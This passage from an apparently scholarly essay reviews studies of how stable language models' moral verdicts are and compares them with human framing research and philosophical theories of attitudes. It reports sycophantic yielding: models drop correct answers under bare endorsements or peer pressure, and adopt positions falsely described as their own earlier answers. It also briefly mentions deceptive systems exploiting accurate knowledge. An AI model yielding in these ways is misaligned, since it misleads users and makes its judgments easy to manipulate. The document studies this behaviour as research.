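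Misleading nudges overturned 67.9% of Llama 3.2 1B's correct factual answers but only 11.5% of its correct moral ones. Such a small model is unlikely to be more confident on moral questions than on factual ones, so it may have kept its moral answers because it tends to pick a particular option letter.

One of Kim and Flanigan's checks does suggest that the models lack settled moral judgments. Among answers the models gave a probability above 90%, misleading nudges overturned 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. Someone with firm moral views should resist most where they are most confident. But the high probabilities don't measure moral confidence if they came from a habit of favoring certain answer letters. The figures also pool seven models that differ widely in how easily they change their answers.

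The study shows that models often change their moral answers in response to an endorsement that gives no reason. Strong nudges changed about 37% of moral answers in each direction. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o changed their answers 10–15% of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so more than 60% of the time. These are all older models.

Reasoning before answering made seven of the nine models more susceptible to misleading nudges. When GPT-4o reasoned for a sentence or two first, the share of its moral answers that misleading nudges overturned rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. Kim and Flanigan had a model classify 500 cases in which a reasoning model gave in to a misleading nudge. On moral questions, 82% of the explanations used the nudge as part of the reasoning, and in 16% the reasoning reached the original answer but the model then gave the other one. On factual questions, the figures were 63% and 35%.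 In one explanation, the model wrote that people commonly accept staying up late to help a boss, "suggesting it is morally acceptable".

This is better evidence for Tennant and colleagues' claim than the flagged phrases are, because the nudges contained no arguments and the models had to supply their own. But the doubts about the answer key also apply to the classification, since the key determined whether a model had given in to a wrong answer or moved to a better one.

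Telling models to judge independently of outside opinion cut the harmful rate on moral questions from 37.1% to 16.3%, and it also cut the beneficial rate from 36.8% to 17.2%. Kim and Flanigan regard the lost corrections as a drawback. But a model that changes its answer only for reasons should ignore an endorsement that comes without an argument, whether the endorsed answer is right or wrong, unless expert opinion on moral questions is itself a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether it is.

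### Starting from the model's own answer

Researchers can measure how far a model's verdict moves without an answer key if they record its initial verdict first. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) did this with 78 dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly for seven models and estimated the probabilities for Claude from 20 repeated answers. Probabilities show small shifts that a single run would usually miss.

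The recorded answer is a weaker measure than a stance because it still depends on how the question is worded. When Wang and Koch reworded 16 of the dilemmas twice, the most probable answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50–75% of them, depending on the model.

In the first experiment, each model received a reminder of its earlier answer and an argument for a position one to six points away. Six of the eight models moved 31–50% of the way to positions one or two points away, but only 7–24% of the way to positions four or more points away. DeepSeek V3.2 moved a larger share of the way to distant positions than to near ones, and distance made little difference to Qwen 2.5. Wang and Koch compare the main pattern to people's tendency to accept views close to their own and reject remote ones, and argue that models have a similar threshold.

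Much of the decline could arise without a threshold. A model that always moved exactly one point would close 50% of a two-point gap and, with the study's mix of distances, about 21% of gaps of four points or more, which matches Qwen 3.7 Max's results. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 moved less than this rule predicts at long distances, so some models do seem to resist distant positions. But a single argument rarely justifies going from strongly favouring an option to strongly opposing it, so moving only a small part of the way may be sensible.

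The effect of distance also largely remained after accounting for how persuasive the arguments were. Claude rated each argument's persuasiveness without knowing its distance from the tested model's answer, and adjusting for these ratings and other features of the arguments changed the estimated effect by 3–19%. On 17 factual questions, arguments for the wrong answer produced no consistent distance effect, and Qwen 3.7 Max's answers did not move at all. This suggests that Qwen's movement on the dilemmas wasn't an automatic response to being argued with, although arguments against a known fact are usually weak.

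### Who is supposed to hold the view

In the second experiment, Wang and Koch left out the argument. They told the model that a position it had not preferred was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The table shows how often the model then gave that position a higher probability than its original answer.

| Model | Its "own" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
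| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

No model adopted a position more often when it was described as the user's than when it was described as the model's own, which is not what we would expect if models simply wanted to please the user. For GPT-4o, much of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, it adopted the position 81% of the time after "Note that your previous answer was" and 13% of the time without "your".

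A model has no record of other conversations, so it can't check a claim about its previous answer. Deferring to such a claim makes some sense, since the earlier answer might have come from more careful thought, but it also means that someone can change a model's verdict without any argument by misreporting what it said before.

Wang and Koch say that newer models are much less sensitive to how the researchers present the planted position, but their figures include a large exception. When the prompt said "Consider position X when answering", GPT-5.4 adopted the position 85% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt presented it as a memory. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 54% and 19%. The models may have read the "Consider" prompt as a request to answer from that position, in which case they were following an instruction rather than changing their minds.

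The researchers then challenged each planted position with an argument for the model's original answer. The planted position survived less than half the time in seven models (26–47% of cases) and 86% of the time in Qwen 2.5. Wang and Koch see a parallel with people who defend a view because they have committed to it. But the challenge was a separate request that repeated the planted line, so the line may simply have kept influencing the model.

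### Three peers

In the third experiment, a model answered, three copies of it argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the model answered again. The table shows how often the probability of its first answer then fell below 50%. The stronger group is GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the weaker group is Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5.

| Peers on the model's side | Peers against it | Five stronger models | Two weaker models |
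|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 3 | 41.5% | 91.5% |

Wang and Koch conclude that the stronger models withstand a majority but often give way when everyone disagrees. In the top row, where nobody opposed them, the stronger models still lost confidence in 14.5% of trials, so opposition accounts for only part of the 41.5%.

Each peer gave an argument, so a model facing three opponents also saw three arguments against its first answer and none for it. A model that responded only to the arguments, and ignored how many peers agreed, might well change its answer then but keep it when a single peer defended it. Telling the model how the peers voted, without their arguments, would show how much the number of peers on each side matters by itself.

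### Which studies can tell the responses apart?

| Study | Pressure without a reason | Pressure with a reason | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | The user's opinion | A new constraint or a new person affected | Yielding, updating and refusing, though the opinion came before any verdict |
| Kim and Flanigan | Experts' or a majority's choice | None | Yielding from holding firm |
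| Wang and Koch, distance | None | An argument for another position | Moving from refusing |
| Wang and Koch, source | A planted position | An argument for the original answer | Yielding from holding firm, and partly yielding from updating |
| Wang and Koch, peers | None | Arguments from three peers | Moving from refusing |

Only Tennant and colleagues directly compare the effects of reasons and opinions on the same dilemmas. In their tests, GPT-5.4 Pro and the Gemini models mostly update on reasons and yield slightly to opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't yield to opinions. It updates on reasons in everyday dilemmas, but in dilemmas for AI agents its behaviour is harder to distinguish from refusal.

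None of the studies compared good arguments with equally forceful bad ones for the same conclusion. A model that updates on reasons should shift more for the good arguments, while one that yields to pressure should shift about as much for both. Wang and Koch have persuasiveness ratings for the 546 arguments in their distance experiment, which they used to check the effect of distance and which could also show whether each model shifted more for better arguments.

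## Are people's moral verdicts any steadier?

A model that changes a fifth of its verdicts when the question changes form looks unprincipled only if people do better on the same kind of question. Psychologists have measured people's consistency for decades. On hard cases, people also change their verdicts when the wording or order changes, and sometimes when asked the same question again a few days later.

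### Wording, order and expertise

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. They also varied the order in which people read several dilemmas. Order changed the answers in a set containing only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other sets. They concluded that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

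*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether training in ethics protects people from order effects by giving philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same pairs of cases in opposite orders. One pair contrasted snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer them your own, and another made the same contrast with oxygen. The table shows the share of each group who judged the act and the omission morally equal.

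| Group | Oxygen, act first | Oxygen, omission first | Vest, act first | Vest, omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Other academics | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Ethics PhDs | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

The effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, although the nine-point difference among ethics PhDs in the oxygen case was not statistically significant. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted, even though principles should help people judge cases consistently. After reading the cases in one order, 62% of the philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% after the other order.

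Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effects in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley cases, participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same options described by the number who would die. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

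Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

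### How often does the wording decide the verdict?

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) uses such results to estimate how often a different presentation would have changed someone's verdict. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When people read first about a stranger buying the car and then about a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse. When the order was reversed, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the verdict of 22% of participants.

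This difference averaged 20 points across 30 statistically significant effects from published studies, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She argues that this may be reliable enough for people to trust their moral intuitions, at least provisionally. Her table also contains 12 comparisons with no significant effect, and including them would lower the average to about 16 points.

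But her method probably underestimates how many people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If half of the people shown each wording approve of an act, the difference between the two groups is zero, even if everyone would have answered differently under the other wording. To count individual changes, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of moral judgments.

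People may have good reasons for some of the largest differences in their verdicts. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, participants were asked whether someone must shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that "you" must do it and 53% said that a man called Jim must. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of person is morally irrelevant, since readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. The same doubt applies to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person retellings.

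### The same patients, two weeks running

The closest human equivalent of a noise floor comes from asking one person the same question repeatedly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two kidney patients should receive the only available organ. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped to opposite sides of the screen and their details reordered, to make the questions harder to recognise.

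The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that match the answer they gave most often, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the larger of two studies, 52 people averaged at least 99% on three questions with an obvious answer. On three questions that divided people, they averaged 86–88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

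Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were steadiest when seven of a patient's eight features favoured the same choice and less steady when the features were evenly balanced. Trolley-style dilemmas produce similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice a person to save others.

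Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes in people's answers. On the three hard questions in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that broke with their usual choice and 6 seconds over answers that matched it. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's answers. Similarly, the form of the question affects models most when they are close to a tie.

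### No opinion, or several considerations?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides, but answers given four years apart were about as closely related as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the link should have weakened over the longer gap. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions while many others had none and answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes.

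John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a different account in 1992. They argued that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind when asked. Their answers can therefore vary even when their considerations don't. For example, suppose someone has ten considerations about two kidney patients, several favoring each, and sides with the majority of three recalled at random. That person could choose one patient today and the other next week.

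| Considerations for patient A | For patient B | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | 44% |
| 7 | 3 | 82% | 30% |
| 8 | 2 | 93% | 12% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The same person can therefore give the same verdict every time on a clear case but vary on a hard one. The account also explains wording effects, because a question about saving lives brings different considerations to mind than one about killing.

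The kidney studies fit this account better than they fit Converse's. Stability rose gradually as the gap between the two patients' scores widened, which a strict division into people with opinions and people without them would not predict. People who were guessing would also have little reason to take longer over their unusual answers. But the results can't rule out non-attitudes, because a person who chose each patient half the time may have had no view of that case.

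Some people also changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Converse's respondents showed no such trend. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they had settled on what mattered or because they wanted to finish faster.

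In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues also found that people's ranking of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma could reverse when the judgment task changed, based on six studies with 719 participants in total. People may therefore construct some moral judgments when they are asked, as the sampling account implies.

### Comparing people with models

These figures can be compared, with caution, to the models' noise floors. If a person gives their usual answer with probability *s*, independently each time, the equivalent of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three-run figure is 3*s*(1 − *s*). After allowing for differences between people, Boerstler and colleagues' larger study implies a floor of about 26–31% on the hard questions and 1–3% on the clear ones. The models' average was 8.3%.

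This doesn't show that models are steadier. The forum posts had five possible verdicts and mixed easy cases with hard ones, while the kidney questions had two possible answers and fell into two extreme groups. The order of the kidney patients also changed between sessions, so the human figure includes any effect of order, which a model's noise floor does not include.

Other differences make people look steadier than they are. Even when the questions are shuffled, people may remember their earlier answers, which a model can't do. Researchers also exclude people who fail attention checks (Keswani and colleagues dropped 183 of 1,410 participants), while studies of models often keep models that can't do the task.

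Researchers can question one model thousands of times and detect a shift of one or two percentage points in its answers, but Boerstler and colleagues had at most 20 answers per person to each repeated question, too few to detect so small a shift in one person. Thousands of runs of one model are also like repeated answers from one person, so they can't be compared with a survey of thousands of people, where answers also vary from person to person.

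The fairest comparisons ask people and models the same questions. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 dilemmas that Persian–English bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models favoured the better overall result in some dilemmas and the moral rule in others. This doesn't show instability, because a test of stability has to change the form of a question while keeping its content. Cheung and colleagues did this with yes/no questions, and people's verdicts were steadier than those of the models they tested.

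Models and people seem to share several kinds of instability. Both are steady on clear cases and waver on close ones, and both are affected by the order of the material and the word used for the verdict. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 short cases using one of four adjectives, and they were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This supports the suspicion that some differences between languages, or between the labels "Asshole" and "At_Fault", come from how strong the words are.

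Small models seem more easily distracted by irrelevant material, such as the stories in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. Some psychologists once reported similar effects in people, such as the smell of Lysol influencing philosophers' judgments in one experiment. Newer research has not supported the stronger claims, and a contributor to The Experimental Philosophy Blog writes that a dirty desk will not radically change anyone's moral judgments.

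People and models differ most clearly in how answer labels affect them. In the kidney studies, a person who always chose the patient on the left would have scored near 50% on every repeated question, but people scored at least 99% on the clear ones and 86–88% on the hard ones. Llama 2 13B tended to choose B on hard cases whatever the text beside it. Larger models do much better, but label and position effects persist in some of them. The sampling account can explain why someone judges differently after reading "kill" instead of "save", because the words direct attention to different moral considerations. It can't explain a preference for the letter B, because the letter is irrelevant to the moral question.

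## How much stability does a moral attitude require?

People waver on hard cases and can reverse a verdict when the wording changes, yet few of us would conclude that they have no moral attitudes. So a moral attitude must be compatible with some instability. Philosophers disagree about how much, and about which kinds of change matter. Theories differ on whether changing a verdict when a friend objects counts against having a moral attitude, but on nearly all of them it does count against it if the verdict depends on whether an option is called A or B.

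### What a moral statement expresses

According to expressivism, moral statements express attitudes such as approval and do not primarily describe facts. The attitude has to be more than a momentary feeling, because a person can condemn something in what Alston, in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments*, calls "a cold dispassionate frame of mind". Expressivists therefore tend to treat the attitude as a disposition, a tendency to act, feel and speak in certain ways when the occasion arises, so someone who disapproves of cruelty still disapproves of it while asleep.

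The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) developed emotivism, a forerunner of expressivism. He defined an attitude as "any psychological disposition of being for or against something", which covers wanting a quiet restaurant as well as condemning theft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he thought a moral attitude had to affect conduct. He imagined a man who seems persuaded that his act was wrong and is keener to do it again for that reason. We would doubt that he really agreed with us, because we had been trying to make him disapprove of the act.

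Stevenson set no minimum for how long an attitude must last. He thought people often enter moral discussions willing to change their own attitudes as well as other people's, and he called such a discussion "an interchange of aims". He also didn't require people to defend their attitudes, since they may be too timid to argue, short of time, or sure that the other person won't change their mind. On this theory, a model that drops a verdict after an objection could have had an attitude and changed it, or kept it and declined to argue.

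Stevenson would also expect some effects of rewording. He held that moral language has emotive meaning, so it can influence attitudes as well as convey facts. If a story says that a guest "stormed out" instead of "left early", the wording may turn a reader against the guest. The letter B has no emotive meaning, so a verdict that depends on which option is labelled B gives no sign of being for or against anything.

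Stevenson understood moral uncertainty as disagreement with oneself. Someone unsure about a proposed law may have conflicting attitudes to it, or may have none yet and want to form one before voting. Leslie Allan defends a version of emotivism based on Stevenson's, but finds Stevenson's treatment of private deliberation as self-persuasion inadequate.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn expects more steadiness. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he says that to hold a value is to have a fairly stable disposition to conduct one's life and discussions in a particular way, and to be set against changing that disposition. A verdict that changes when someone says "I disagree" is poor evidence of a value in this sense. Blackburn also calls such attitudes "stances", but he means something stronger than the leaning that researchers estimate by averaging over equivalent forms.

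A person can be set against changing a moral attitude and still doubt it. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out an account of doubt that he traces to Blackburn. On this account, to wonder whether abortion is wrong is to wonder what attitude you would take if you were improved in ways you yourself would welcome, such as being better informed or cleverer. This suggests sorting changes of verdict by whether the speaker can regard the new verdict as an improvement. They can if it changed after new facts or more careful thought, but not if it changed only because the options were listed in the opposite order.

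The expressivist Allan Gibbard ties moral judgment to norms. In his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he called the state of mind behind a normative statement "accepting a system of norms", a phrase he later described in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* as a first approximation. In the book, accepting a norm involves being disposed to avow it in free discussion and to answer demands for consistency there. Accepting a norm therefore includes being ready to defend it, but only when discussion is free.

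Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from being in the grip of one. His example is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. On Gibbard's reading, many of them accepted a norm against hurting the victim but were in the grip of norms of obedience and cooperation. Someone who gives in to pressure may therefore still accept the norm they broke, and we could find out whether they do by asking them later.

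Asking a model again in a new conversation doesn't show whether it accepted the user's view or only gave in, because the pressure is absent from the new conversation and the model will return to its original verdict either way. A more informative test would remove the pressure within the same conversation, for example by having the user say that they want a frank opinion and won't mind disagreement.

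In his later work, Gibbard compares moral judgments to plans, and plans have to be consistent in a way that feelings don't. You can feel torn between staying on a call and helping your roommate, but you can't coherently plan to do both. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it would leave the call, and "no" again when asked whether it would stay, it could have mixed feelings of the kind Stevenson allowed, but it couldn't have a plan.

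A speaker can utter a moral sentence without having the attitude it expresses. Alston understands expressing an attitude as using the rules of language to represent oneself as having it, which an insincere speaker can do. An expressivist can therefore agree that a model's "That was wrong" expresses disapproval and still ask whether the model disapproves.

### Certain but easily moved, unsure but steady

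In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002, reprinted 2004), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that expressivists leave out part of what a moral judgment is. He describes evaluative judgments as resembling beliefs, because people hold them with more or less confidence, and desires, because they can move people to act.

Smith distinguishes three features of such a judgment. Certitude is how confident the person is, and importance is how good or bad they judge the thing to be. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) says he is as sure that lying is wrong as he is that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but he judges torture to be much worse. Robustness is how little the person's confidence changes as they reflect and receive new information.

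Because these features vary separately, a person can be certain but quick to change their mind, or unsure but steady. Suppose Rosa and Tomas are asked whether it is wrong to keep quiet when you know that a friend's partner is cheating. Both think that if it is wrong, it is seriously wrong. They then learn two more facts.

| Confidence that keeping quiet is wrong | Rosa | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 60% |
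| After learning that the friend once said she would rather not know | 30% | 55% |
| After learning that the friend was joking | 90% | 60% |

Rosa and Tomas look unstable on different tests. If each answers "wrong" as often as their initial confidence suggests, Rosa would contradict herself about 10% of the time when asked the identical question twice, and Tomas 48% of the time. Given the first new fact, Rosa would usually reverse her verdict, while Tomas would hardly change. He may be steady because he has thought about such cases for years and already allowed for friends who would rather not know, or because he is ignoring a good reason.

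People don't usually answer in proportion to their confidence, and someone who is 60% sure that an act is wrong may say "wrong" every time. A model sampled at a temperature of 1 does answer in proportion to its probabilities. Its noise floor, meaning how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, may therefore reflect something like certitude, unless a bias toward a particular word or option letter distorts it.

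Smith's account sets no minimum for robustness. A judgment that one new fact can overturn is still a judgment, so changing it after a relevant argument shows at most that it was not very robust. But Model X reversed its confident answer when the labels on the options changed, so it has no single level of confidence whose robustness we could measure.

Smith used the three features against expressivism. A belief that an act is wrong has a degree of confidence (certitude) and a degree of wrongness (importance), and both can be more or less stable over time. A desire, he argued, varies only in strength and stability, so it has no separate features to match certitude and importance. If he is right, moral judgments can't simply be desires.

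Lenman replies that an expressivist can explain certitude as confidence about what one's improved self would want, and importance as how strongly that self would want it. But people who have never thought about an improved self, including young children, also seem more confident of some moral judgments than others.

Makins replies instead that even a simple desire has more structure than Smith allowed, because people can be for and against the same thing at once. He cites Plato's story of Leontius, who longs to look at some corpses and is disgusted by the wish. On a single scale from wanting to look to wanting not to, Leontius would score in the middle, the same as someone who doesn't care. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately, which distinguishes the two people. Makins argues that this kind of ambivalence can play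 the role of moral doubt.

If a model's verdicts split evenly between "wrong" and "not wrong", it could have two strong opposed attitudes or no attitude, the second being close to what Converse called a non-attitude. Ratings from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", such as Huang's, don't separate these possibilities either, because both can produce a rating in the middle. Asking the model separately how strong the case for an act is and how strong the case against it is, with each question in several equivalent forms, would help to distinguish them.

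### Attitudes as patterns

Eric Schwitzgebel, who with Cushman ran the order experiments on philosophers, offers a general account of attitudes that doesn't depend on expressivism. According to *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, having an attitude mainly means fitting a stereotype. People expect someone who disapproves of meddling to say so when asked, to feel irritated when they see it, and to hesitate before doing it themselves. The more of these tendencies a person has, the better they fit. The main rival view is that an attitude is content stored in the mind, which a person either has or lacks.

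On the dispositional view, whether someone really disapproves of something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. A man might condemn meddling whenever he reads about other couples, yet constantly correct his own girlfriend and feel a little guilty about it. He fits the stereotype of someone who disapproves of meddling in some respects and not in others, so he is in between. Once all his tendencies are known, there is nothing more to find out about whether he disapproves.

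Verdicts are only one part of the dispositional stereotype for a moral attitude, and a few stray ones do little to show that someone lacks the attitude. *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011) agrees with Zaller and Feldman that such judgments depend on what comes to mind at the time, but it also assumes that each person's judgments have a stable component. A dispositionalist can accept both claims, because a lasting tendency can produce varied answers around a steady average.

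On the dispositional view, a moral attitude should produce verdicts that lean the same way across rewordings and related cases, with exceptions that ordinary people would find understandable. People would understand softening a verdict for a distressed friend, but not condemning an act only when "wrong" is the last answer option. The view's weakness is that it requires an attitude to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree", which leaves open whether a flip rate of 10% or 40% is too high.

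On interpretive views, associated with the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, the best overall interpretation of someone's behaviour determines which attitudes they have. This offers a way to compare explanations of a model's verdicts. Suppose a model judges one act in eight equivalent forms, and "wrong" is the last option in four of them. The table shows how many of its verdicts fit each of two explanations.

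| The model's answers | Fit "It disapproves of the act" | Fit "It picks the last option" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" in seven of the eight forms | 7 | 3 or 5 |
| "Wrong" only where that option comes last | 4 | 8 |
| "Wrong" wherever that option comes last, and in two of the other four | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, disapproval best explains the answers despite the flip. In the second row, attributing disapproval to the model does not help explain the answers. In the third row, the best explanation is mild disapproval combined with a tendency to choose the last option. Huang's method separates a moral stance from such a tendency in this way.

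Davidson thought that an attitude makes sense only as part of a largely coherent system, so eight verdicts on one act would not be enough to establish one. Without that requirement, an interpreter could explain any pattern of verdicts by inventing an odd enough attitude, such as disapproval of meddling only when the question mentions it first. The attitude has to help predict verdicts on other couples and other kinds of interference. Interpretive views are therefore compatible with many flips, as long as the moral content of the cases still predicts the verdicts better than the form of the question does.

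### Conditions for a belief inside a model

The theories so far were developed for people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for language models. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a model can't receive a payout. Researchers can inspect every computation inside a model, though. One method is to train a probe, a small separate program that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the model treats a sentence as true.

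Herrmann and Levinstein argue that an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four conditions. Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means it obeys logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity means it works the same way across subjects, and use means the model relies on it to produce its output.

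No condition is enough by itself. Earlier probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

Coherence is the standard for belief that carries over best to moral attitudes. If a model disapproves of lying to a friend, it should still disapprove when the question is faithfully reworded or the answers are relabelled. Logical consistency carries over less easily, because believing both that a sentence is true and that it is false is a mistake, but being both drawn to and repelled by an act, like Leontius, may be a reasonable response to a hard case.

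Accuracy is hard to apply to moral attitudes, because hard cases have no agreed answers and, on a traditional expressivist view, moral verdicts don't describe facts. Clear cases could partly replace factual questions as a test. Davidson thought interpreters must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about obvious matters, and a model that approved of running over pedestrians would be hard to interpret as having a moral outlook. But success on clear cases may show only that the model represents what most people condemn. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem about truth, which is easy to confuse with what most Westerners believe.

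Uniformity would mean that a model represents wrongness the same way for cheating, cruelty and broken promises. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since it mainly makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. It seems even less essential for moral attitudes, because a person's disgust at one wrong and anger at another may both count as disapproval even if they work quite differently.

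The use condition has to be stronger for disapproval than for belief. Researchers can test whether a model uses its beliefs by altering its internal representation of truth and checking whether its answers get worse. Herrmann and Levinstein note that honest and deceptive systems both benefit from true beliefs, so using a belief doesn't reveal what the system is trying to do. Similarly, a manipulator may use accurate knowledge of what people consider wrong to avoid getting caught. A representation of disapproval has to discourage the act itself, so strengthening it should make the model less willing to recommend the act or carry it out as an agent, as well as more likely to call it wrong.

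Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation, but they set no condition for stability over time. Their proposal is therefore demanding about rewording but offers little guidance on a model that changes its verdict when a user objects.

### Which changes count against an attitude

On any of these theories, a change of verdict between languages is evidence against the model having a moral attitude only if the two verdict words are about equally strong and the translation keeps the story's relevant facts.

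The table applies when these conditions hold and the flips exceed the noise floor. "Rewording" means a change of phrasing that keeps the facts the same, "format" means the labels, their order or the yes/no form, and "pressure" means an objection that gives no reason.

| Theory | Rewording | Format | Language | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson: being for or against | Not if the new words are more loaded | Yes | Not if the new words are more loaded | No |
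| Blackburn: a settled value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gibbard: accepting norms | Yes | Yes, especially contradictory answers | Yes | Only if the change outlasts the pressure |
| Smith: certitude, importance, robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it suggests low robustness |
| Schwitzgebel: fitting a stereotype | By degrees | By degrees | By degrees | Less, if politeness explains it |
| Davidson and Lewis: best interpretation | If wording predicts verdicts better than content does | If format predicts them better | If language predicts them better | If the user's wishes predict them better |
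| Herrmann and Levinstein: belief-like representation | Yes, by degrees | Yes, by degrees | Yes, by degrees | Left open |

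## Do shifting verdicts show that there is no attitude?

Some researchers have taken models' unstable answers as a sign that there is no moral view behind them. The simplest version of this argument has three steps.

1. If a model had a moral attitude to an act, it would give the same verdict on that act in every equivalent form of the question.
2. Models give different verdicts when only the form changes.
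3. So their verdicts do not express moral attitudes.

Oh and Demberg come close to stating the first step. They write that a model with intrinsic leanings towards some values would not vary its answers so much, especially not because of small changes in formatting. They conclude that models differ fundamentally from people, whose opinions reflect deeply held beliefs. Moore and colleagues also assume that having a value requires some consistency, but they dispute the second step because their larger models were at least as consistent as their human participants.

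Even if the first two steps are true, the conclusion covers only the cases where the verdict flips. A model whose verdicts on euthanasia flip may still give steady verdicts about running over pedestrians. To conclude that it has no moral attitudes at all, we would also need to know that the steady verdicts come from the same source as the unsteady ones.

### The compass that spins

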